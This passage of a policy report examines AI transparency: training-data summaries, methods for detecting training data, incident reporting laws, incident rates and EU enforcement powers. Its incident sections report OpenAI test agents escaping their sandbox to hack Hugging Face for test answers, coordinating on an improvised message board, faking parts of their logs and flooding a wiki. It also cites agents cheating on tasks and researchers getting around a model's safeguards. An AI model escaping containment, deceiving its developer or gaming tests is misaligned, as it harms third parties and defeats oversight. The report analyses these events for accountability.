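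The group also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Four are from IBM and two are from Writer, the companies that disclosed the most in the 2025 Transparency Index. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may share a summary with another model, which the rules allow if the content is identical. Summaries are also hard to find, and the group discovered some developers' summary pages almost by accident.

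OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on time, a day before the model went on sale in the EU. OpenAI completed the form but left out the most useful information. The template requires domain names, but OpenAI instead describes categories of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

OpenAI also reports using public datasets of text, images, audio and video, but names only Common Crawl, for text. Any image dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public image data should be on the list. If none was that large, OpenAI must have used at least 34 public image datasets, since 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. The same applies to audio and video. OpenAI could have used that many, but an incomplete list seems more likely.

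When asked whether it had licensed data from rights-holders, OpenAI left "yes" and "no" unticked, added a third box, "other", and described "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives. It answered "no" to whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on user interactions with "the AI model", but "yes" to interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. Both answers may be accurate, because the public hadn't yet used GPT-6 Astra, but someone who read only the first could wrongly conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained the model on user data.

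The Swiss team behind Apertus filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. It got full marks for its account of public datasets, where the form requires names and links. Its job was easier than OpenAI's because it trained on openly available data and had no licensing deals or user data to describe. Even so, its transparency grade fell from A to B+ with the next version, Apertus 1.5. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* notes that the team reported using crawlers for that version but gave no further details of how it used them.

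### The case for coarse summaries

The Commission had already accepted much of the developers' argument when it wrote the template. Recital 107 of the AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive rather than technically detailed and that takes account of trade secrets. The Commission reasoned that rights-holders who have signed a licence already know about it, so the public form needs little information about licensed data. It also didn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, so that they could keep their methods of selecting and preparing data confidential.

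Rights-holders reply that they can't enforce their rights over works they don't know a developer has used. In March 2025, large copyright organisations made a related complaint that the draft Code of Practice's rules on web crawlers were too weak to give authors and performers any "meaningful assistance", as Fortune (2025) reported.

Developers have a fairly strong case for withholding the proportions of each source, which are expensive to work out and which rivals could copy. Their case for withholding domain names is much weaker. Competitors would learn something from a list of the largest sites, but the Commission had already considered that when it limited the list to the top 10%. Developers who give categories instead of domain names are claiming a second exemption that the template doesn't offer. Like Wan and colleagues, Orr blames copyright lawsuits, which would explain why even developers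 who name their crawlers leave out the domain names.

Orr also objects that better lists of contents still wouldn't explain why a developer chose the data. For instance, a crawler's method for choosing pages can favour older, well-linked sites in English, and no current form covers that method. This matters a lot to researchers studying bias, but less to a publisher that only wants to know whether its articles are in the data.

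The Commission's notice recommends that developers tell rights-holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on a particular domain that isn't on the public list. This is a sensible compromise, since a developer could answer without revealing anything about its other sources, but the recommendation is voluntary.

### Testing whether a model saw a particular text

If a developer doesn't say where its training data came from, outsiders have to look for evidence themselves. The main methods need different kinds of access, and a negative result from any of them is much weaker evidence than a positive one.

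| Method | Access needed | What a positive result shows | Why a negative result may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The model's probabilities for a given text | Weak evidence that it trained on that text | The model barely changed after seeing the text |
| Dataset inference | The same, plus similar texts known to be unused | Stronger evidence about a whole collection | The collection is too small |
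| Planted markers | Usually the same; someone must plant the marker before collection | Strong evidence, with a known false-alarm rate | The developer filtered out the marker, or it appeared too rarely |
| Extraction | Ordinary prompts | The model trained on some copy of the passage | The model didn't memorise it, or safeguards blocked it |
| Crawler logs | The website's own server records | The crawler fetched the page | The text arrived by another route |

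Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than other text, and membership inference relies on this difference. The tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigns to each token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and it is low when the model predicts the passage well. Some text, such as a standard software licence, is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it, so testers often subtract a second model's loss or look only at the least predictable words. The tester then classifies passages that score below a cut-off as training data.

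Anyone can run this test on a model with downloadable weights. The companies behind closed models mostly don't return probabilities for text users supply, so outsiders usually can't run it on those models.

Researchers who test whether a text was in a model's training data often report the results as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), Shi and colleagues reported an average AUC of 0.72 for a method that scores a text by its least predictable words. The training texts were old Wikipedia articles, and the unused ones were articles about events in 2023, after the models were trained.

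This comparison was seriously flawed because a test could do well just by detecting that one article mentioned 2023, without measuring anything about what the model had seen. Das, Zhang and Tramèr checked eight published test sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). They found that simple methods based only on dates or differences in vocabulary, without using a model at all, beat the best membership tests on those sets.

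Duan and colleagues avoided the problem in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and drew both the training texts and the unused texts from the same collection. Most tests for whether a text was in the training data did barely better than guessing on models with up to 12 billion parameters. A large model is often trained on a text only once among hundreds of billions of tokens, so the text has little effect on the model. Unused texts also share many phrases with training texts, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

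In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it, to measure how much the text changed their predictions. This worked better than earlier tests that needed less compute, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. The largest of these models had about 1 billion parameters, and nobody outside a frontier developer could afford to train a set of comparison models for one of its systems.

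Most of a test's positive results can be wrong even if it has a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer trained on 1,000 of 10,000 texts, and a test flags 5% of the texts used and 1% of those not used. It correctly flags 50 texts and wrongly flags 90, so about 36% of its positives are correct. If the developer had trained on half of the texts, about 83% would be correct.

In the first example, a negative result is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use a text. Of the 9,860 texts that the test doesn't flag, 950 were in the training data. If an author started with a 10% estimate that the developer had used her book, a negative result would lower it only to 9.6%.

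Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make 85% of the positives correct, but the tester would have to show that the rate was that low. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that this is normally impossible. The tester would need to know how the model would have scored the text if it had not been trained on it, and that version of the model does not exist.

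### Testing a whole collection

A publisher with thousands of articles can combine many weak signals that a model was trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini, Jia and colleagues, compares the suspect collection with similar texts that the developer can't have used. The method runs many membership tests on both sets and uses part of the data to learn which tests separate them best. It then checks, on the remaining texts, whether the model predicts the suspect collection better than the comparison set by more than chance would explain.

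The improvement comes from averaging. Suppose training lowers the average score by a tenth of the standard deviation between texts. For a single text, this gives an AUC of about 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. With 100 texts in each set, the difference between the two averages is 0.7 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it is 2.2 times its standard error, and a difference that large would happen by chance only about once in 80 tests.

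Maini and colleagues tried their method on the Pythia models. It separated training text from unused text in every part of the training data they tested, with no false positives, though their standard of evidence was fairly lenient (p < 0.1).

A suitable second set is hard to find. Unpublished drafts may be less polished than published articles, and later articles cover later events, so the old problem with dates can return. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing texts with ones written by a model trained to imitate the collection, then corrects for the remaining differences between real and generated text. This makes the test practical for many more authors, but its error rate depends on how good the correction is, and a developer would challenge that in court.

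### Planting text in advance

Authors can avoid the comparison problem by adding a marker to their work before anyone collects it. For example, an author generates 1,000 random strings of text, publishes one at random and keeps the others secret. The probability that a model later predicts the published string better than all 999 secret ones by chance is exactly 1 in 1,000. Because the author chose the string at random, nobody has to guess how the model would have behaved without the text.

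Getting the model to memorise the marker is difficult. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues planted strings in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could detect strings of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.75, but not shorter or less frequent ones. Larger models memorise more. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia looked for random strings already in the training data of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that appeared at least 90 times.

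A news site could put the same hidden string on thousands of pages, but developers routinely delete repeated text. Varying a few words in each copy helps, because models also memorise near-duplicates. A developer looking for strings of gibberish could still remove them, and the method doesn't help authors whose work is already in a dataset.

### Passages that the model can repeat

Extraction is the easiest evidence to explain to a court. The tester gives a model the beginning of a passage and checks whether the model continues the passage word for word. A match of 50 tokens or more in ordinary prose is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The tester must also check that the model isn't using a search tool to find the text.

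In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely models were to reproduce each 50-token passage of a book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 42% of the passages in the first Harry Potter book at least half the time. The models had memorised much less of most books tested.

The equivalent figure for the 65-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model was 4.4%. Meta had reported training that model on Books3, which includes the Harry Potter books. So a model can train on an entire famous novel and fail to repeat most of it, and it would probably repeat even less of an obscure book.

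Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extended the method to closed models in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They prompted each model with the start of a book and kept telling it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% after the researchers got around its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue and reproduced only 4%.

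These differences mainly reflect how well each company's safeguards worked, so they don't show that OpenAI used less of the book. A positive result also doesn't show whether the developer bought the book, downloaded a pirated file or collected long quotations from fan sites. Only the developer's records could show that, which is why court discovery matters so much in copyright cases. A developer could also produce its own proof of training data, which "Checking a reported figure without publishing the records" covers.

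### Crawler logs

Website owners can look for evidence of collection without access to the model. A web server records the time of each visit, the page, the visitor's internet address and the name the visitor gives. Anyone can use a crawler's name, so the owner can check the address against those the developer has published, as OpenAI does for its crawler, GPTBot. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) explains that developers that signed the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice have committed to publishing which crawlers they use. But in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found that some summaries, including Mistral's, still didn't name them.

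Logs of crawler visits can be good evidence that a developer copied a page. In a 2025 lawsuit, Reddit alleged that Anthropic's crawlers had visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. But developers filter out much of what they collect, so a visit doesn't prove that they trained on the page.

A developer may have a page's text even if the website's logs show no visit from its crawler. It may have obtained the text from Common Crawl, a data supplier or someone else's copy of the page, or collected it before it had a named crawler. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists crawled data from approximately March 2013 to May 2026 and names only one crawler, GPTBot. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and introduced GPTBot in August 2023. A website owner who searched the logs for GPTBot would therefore find no record of anything collected in the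 first ten years of that period.

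## Counting incidents and working out rates

A developer can work out its training compute from its own records, but it can count only the incidents that somebody noticed. Turning that count into a rate also requires a measure of use, which developers rarely publish. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't solve either problem. They require developers to report the worst incidents, mostly in confidence, but not how much people used the model.

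### What a developer must report, and who sees it

| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
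| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
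| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has also chosen a 72-hour deadline and much the same definition of an incident as California.

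The public will see very little of these reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's reports go to the authorities, not the public. California exempts its reports from public records requests, but from January 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. New York's new office will also report once a year.

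A total of zero in California's summary could mean that nothing serious happened or that developers did not report incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees these rules, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### How the definition decides the count

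In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models should have had no internet access, but they found a way to get online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack.

The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models counts as zero incidents in California, where an official from the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. It counts as one in the EU, where OpenAI reported it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, seems to have counted it twice, first as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and a week later as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*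 (2026). The second entry mentions four other platforms, so a count of victims would come to five.

California's answer follows from how legislators amended the bill. The amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that hacking had to cause physical harm to count in California, whereas New York's bill at the time covered hacking with only the potential for serious harm. New York has since adopted California's definition, so it probably would not have counted the hack either.

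Deception of the developer is the only incident category in SB 53 that doesn't require any harm. Some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems close to fitting that category. SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation was designed to test hacking, so California could have argued that the exclusion didn't apply. It would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

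Lawyers also disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report the hack. It killed nobody and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report this hack but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters says the hack probably didn't have to be reported, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. This reading fits the unreleased model that led the attack but is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and had apparently been released by then.

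If Küsters is right, the EU's count will leave out much of what developers' most capable models do, since developers test those models for months before selling them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting rules explicitly cover training, evaluation and internal use, along with near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the Code of Practice already expects developers to consider near misses when they reassess their risks. But the Code doesn't require developers to report near misses, so a developer may well know of more of them than the regulator does.

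### When developers, authorities and the public found out in 2026

| Incident | When the developer knew | When it told authorities | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, July | Early signs in late May; security alert on 19 July; connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | AI Office, apparently on 20 or 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
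| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts, May | Leadership knew weeks before September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents use the software registry RubyGems, May | Unclear | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 11 September, from outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | About a month before it told the government | By email to a general public inbox | September |
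| Google's Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Nearly two months before the public | Unclear | When *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. It didn't know who was responsible when it published a security notice on 16 July and told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. Yet in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board. A legal deadline that starts when "the developer" becomes aware is harder to apply when one team knows something another doesn't.

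The wiki case depended even more on outsiders. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received roughly 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI had treated the posts as a research finding about misalignment (a model doing things its developer didn't intend) rather than a security incident. That distinction is reasonable, and The Next Web agrees that the posts don't fit neatly into any of the Code's categories. But the distinction also lets a company keep an event off the incident list by sending it to a different team.

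The RubyGems case is harder to classify because the researchers and OpenAI disagree about what happened. The researchers say OpenAI's agents looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. People running an outside database have to decide whether to count such a case without seeing the agents' logs.

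On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary disclosure framework, with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new internal process for reporting problems. The number of publicly known incidents at OpenAI rose by six that day without any new model behaviour. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, developers, hacked companies and government evaluators rather than through the compulsory reporting systems.

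### What OpenAI told the EU

Accounts of what OpenAI told the EU seem to conflict. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). But a Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* said on 31 July that both companies had privately told the Commission about their incidents before they became public.

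Both accounts can be true. OpenAI connected its agents to the hack on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. If it told the Commission first, it did so no more than about a day earlier, so members of parliament could easily have heard nothing until the blog post.

The second contradiction concerns whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that when journalists asked the Commission about the wiki on 7 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took this to mean a report about the wiki. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, however, OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but neither the wiki nor RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had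 not reported RubyGems. Regnier was therefore most likely referring to the Hugging Face report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the hack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation also covers Anthropic. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU ("Legal powers to obtain the records" covers these requests). So four months after the hack, the regulator with the strongest powers in this area did not have a count it trusted.

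### The two numbers missing from a rate

A reported count is the number of incidents that happened multiplied by the share that somebody detected. Suppose a developer's models cause 1,000 incidents in one year and it detects 10% of them, so it reports 100. The next year its models cause 500, but it has improved its monitoring and detects 30%, so it reports 150. Its record looks 50% worse even though its models caused half as many incidents.

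Only the developer can search most of the evidence. OpenAI, for example, uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, and then checks whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Even this search leaves out users whose settings don't allow OpenAI to use their data. When an agent damages someone else's system, the victim may notice first but be unable to tell whose agent it was. Hugging Face couldn't tell, which is presumably why GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers.

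The amount of use causes a different problem, because "use" can mean several things. Consider two hypothetical developers over one month:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 120 | 60 |
| Users | 10 million | 10 million |
| Conversations | 600 million | 100 million |
| Agent tasks | 40 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million users | 12 | 6 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.2 | 0.6 |
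| Incidents per million agent tasks | 3 | 12 |

B looks twice as safe as A per user, three times as dangerous per conversation and four times as dangerous per agent task. All three comparisons are arithmetically correct. The last one makes sense only if the incidents happened during agent tasks, so a developer would need to break down its incidents by the same categories as its use. Even a task is a rough unit, since one agent may spend a minute renaming files and another two days rewriting a program.

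A rate per user is useful for estimating how many people need help, and a rate per task is useful for deciding whether to let an agent work on a company's servers. A regulator that asked for the incident count and all three measures of use could work out whichever rate it needed. At present, it would have to ask for these figures separately, and the public can't request them.

### What outsiders can count

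A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports and public submissions. Its editors group those about the same event. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by about half. Neither trend is very reliable, because the database covers far more than ChatGPT, including deepfakes and facial recognition, and its count also rises when journalists become more interested in AI.

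The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news stories, which lets it cover many more of them but can also produce two entries for one event, as happened with the Hugging Face hack. The monitor also lists "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its future models might pose high cybersecurity risks, and the monitor logged the warning itself as a hazard (OECD, *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). Anyone who adds hazards to incidents is therefore partly counting press statements, and a company that warns people about its models can end up with a longer record than one that doesn't.

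These databases are still very good for finding out what kinds of things go wrong. A hospital buying a chatbot can learn a lot from twenty well-documented failures without knowing how common they are.

Complaint counts leave out people who don't know where to complain or don't realise that an AI system was involved. *WIRED* obtained the complaints about ChatGPT that the US Federal Trade Commission received from January 2023 to August 2025. There were only 200, although a service with hundreds of millions of users must have had more dissatisfied customers. Many of the complaints were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but a few described severe delusions.

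Tests avoid the missing denominator problem because the tester knows how many times it ran the model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These are real rates, but only for those scenarios. If one in 100 real tasks gave an agent a similar chance to cheat, a model that cheats in 4% of test runs would cheat in one of every 2,500 tasks. If only one in 10,000 tasks did, it would cheat in one of every 250,000. Nobody outside the developers knows how often such chances arise. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Cheating often harms nobody, so these rates don't measure harm. The ranking is more likely than the percentages to hold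 in real use, at least where the gaps are as large as the one between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't all see, and it works for incidents too. Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The first list caught 30 of the 150 incidents on the second, or 20%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 200 entries are 20% of the total, which is therefore 1,000:

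Estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 320 different incidents (200 + 150 − 30), so about 680 are missing from both. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about 300 either way. Matching errors also affect it. If the researchers failed to recognise ten incidents that were on both lists under different names, the true overlap is 40 and the estimated total falls to 750.

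The biggest problem is that the estimate assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on the press, so a widely reported incident will probably be on both lists and an obscure one on neither. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low.

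Suppose there were 10,000 incidents, newspapers covered 1,000 of them, and each list independently picked up some of those 1,000. If the lists had 200 and 150 entries, with 30 in common, the formula would give 1,000. The result would be the same whether newspapers had missed 900 incidents or 90,000, because the formula would be estimating only the number they covered.

A regulator could get a better estimate from lists that come from different kinds of source, such as developers' confidential reports and reports from companies whose systems were hacked. These wouldn't be fully independent either, since a victim's complaint may prompt the developer to report, and that extra overlap would make the estimated total too low. But if one list mostly covers chatbots and the other mostly covers agents, they will have few cases in common and the formula will give too high a total.

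### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published a set of rates that nobody else could have calculated. It searched ChatGPT conversations for signs of serious mental distress and estimated how common they were in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
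| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same user may appear in more than one row. For suicide, the two percentages also differ slightly in definition, because the share of users includes only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. The choice of denominator again makes a large difference. The rate of possible psychosis or mania is seven times higher per user than per message.

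Outsiders couldn't check any of this because they had neither the conversations nor the software that classified them. As with membership inference, most of the flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. If the software wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row would be there by mistake. It could also have missed many people in real trouble. OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are difficult to detect and measure because they are rare, and that its estimates might change significantly.

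The figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's distress. Many people have suicidal thoughts, and some of ChatGPT's 800 million users will inevitably mention them to it. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to follow similar people who use it different amounts, or at least compare the same measure over time. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* that the company should publish these figures regularly. That would help reveal trends if OpenAI kept its definitions and software the same, or recalculated the old figures whenever it changed them.

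Despite these weaknesses, the disclosure was valuable. Before it, outsiders had a few news stories, lawsuits and complaints, and couldn't tell whether the number of people involved was closer to a thousand or a million.

### How the US reports crashes of automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. Its order covers driverless cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the June 2025 version, companies had five days to report the most serious crashes and reported minor ones involving driverless cars monthly.

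NHTSA's crash reporting rules are stricter than the AI laws in two useful ways. The reporting threshold for driverless cars is low, at $1,000 of property damage, so the reports include many crashes in which nobody was hurt. NHTSA also publishes a spreadsheet with a row for each report, including the company's name, which neither the EU nor California will do for AI incidents.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the written description of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla did this for its robotaxi crashes in 2025, while Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company, left its descriptions readable. A reader can learn from a redacted entry that a car hit a cyclist, but not who turned into whose path.

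The spreadsheet also has no mileage. Fifty crashes in 50 million miles is a far better record than ten in a million, but the federal data would show only the crash counts. NHTSA warns against using the reports to compare companies. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate, but a company with a worse record has little reason to do the same. California's disengagement reports (covered in "How missing and wrong figures change decisions") do include mileage from companies testing automated cars.

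Companies also differ in how they detect crashes. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. The company with the best sensors can therefore appear to have the most crashes.

Car crashes are much easier to count than AI incidents. They happen in a particular place and often leave damage, a police report and an insurance claim, so researchers can check a company's list against records it didn't write. If an AI agent gets round a restriction during a test, the only traces may be in the developer's logs.

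## Legal powers to obtain the records

If only a developer has a record of a figure, someone with legal power has to ask for it. In the EU, this is mainly the Commission, which can demand almost any record relevant to compliance with the AI Act. No federal regulator in the United States has comparable powers over AI models. Records there become available through consumer protection investigations, lawsuits, stock-market filings and whistleblowers. These sources mostly provide information about training data or incidents, and rarely about compute or energy.

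### How the EU's powers work

The AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't settle its concerns, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But in March 2026 an official said that larger developers were hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

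The European Commission's first formal step is to request information. *Article 91* lets it ask for the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. That includes the compute and energy figures in Annex XI and the records behind them, such as chip-hours and electricity bills. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

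Article 91 requests go only to the developer. The Commission can ask a developer for the bills from its cloud company, but it can't use this article to ask the cloud company whether those bills are complete.

It is less clear what a developer risks by not answering. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. It has to answer only if the Commission repeats the request in a formal decision. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar process for AI, in which a developer that doesn't answer gets a second request and risks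 a fine if it ignores that one too.

However, the AI Act doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of request. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine and doesn't require a second request, so the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the first.

The AI Office can then evaluate the model if the developer's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, according to RGPD's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission demands access by formal decision. It may ask for source code, model weights and the servers that run the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did.

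The Commission's power to access a model is very strong for testing what the model can do, but weaker for checking how the developer made it. The weights would give the Commission the parameter count but not the number of training tokens, and it needs both to estimate pretraining compute. Access to the servers could let its experts measure the energy used per answer. Neither the weights nor server access would show how much electricity the training took or where the developer got the books in its training data.

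The Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*, 2024). If a developer leaves an energy field blank, the obvious measure is to ask it to fill in the figure. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest. A missing energy figure is unlikely to meet that test.

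Finally, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

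| Step | What the Commission can demand | Risk of silence or refusal | Risk of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Documents, figures and explanations | In practice a second request; a fine under the text of the Act | Fine |
| Model evaluation | Access to the model, its code, weights and servers | Fine | Fine, if the developer misstates information the Commission requested |
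| Corrective measures | Compliance, lower risk, or withdrawal of the model | Fine | The Commission can reopen a case it closed because of false information |
| Fine proceedings | A written reply, if the developer wants to give one | The Commission decides without it | As above |

The maximum fine is the same for breaking a rule, ignoring a question about it and answering falsely, so hiding a breach doesn't lower the maximum. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each new request restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A false compute figure supplied in 2026 could therefore lead to a fine in the mid-2030s.

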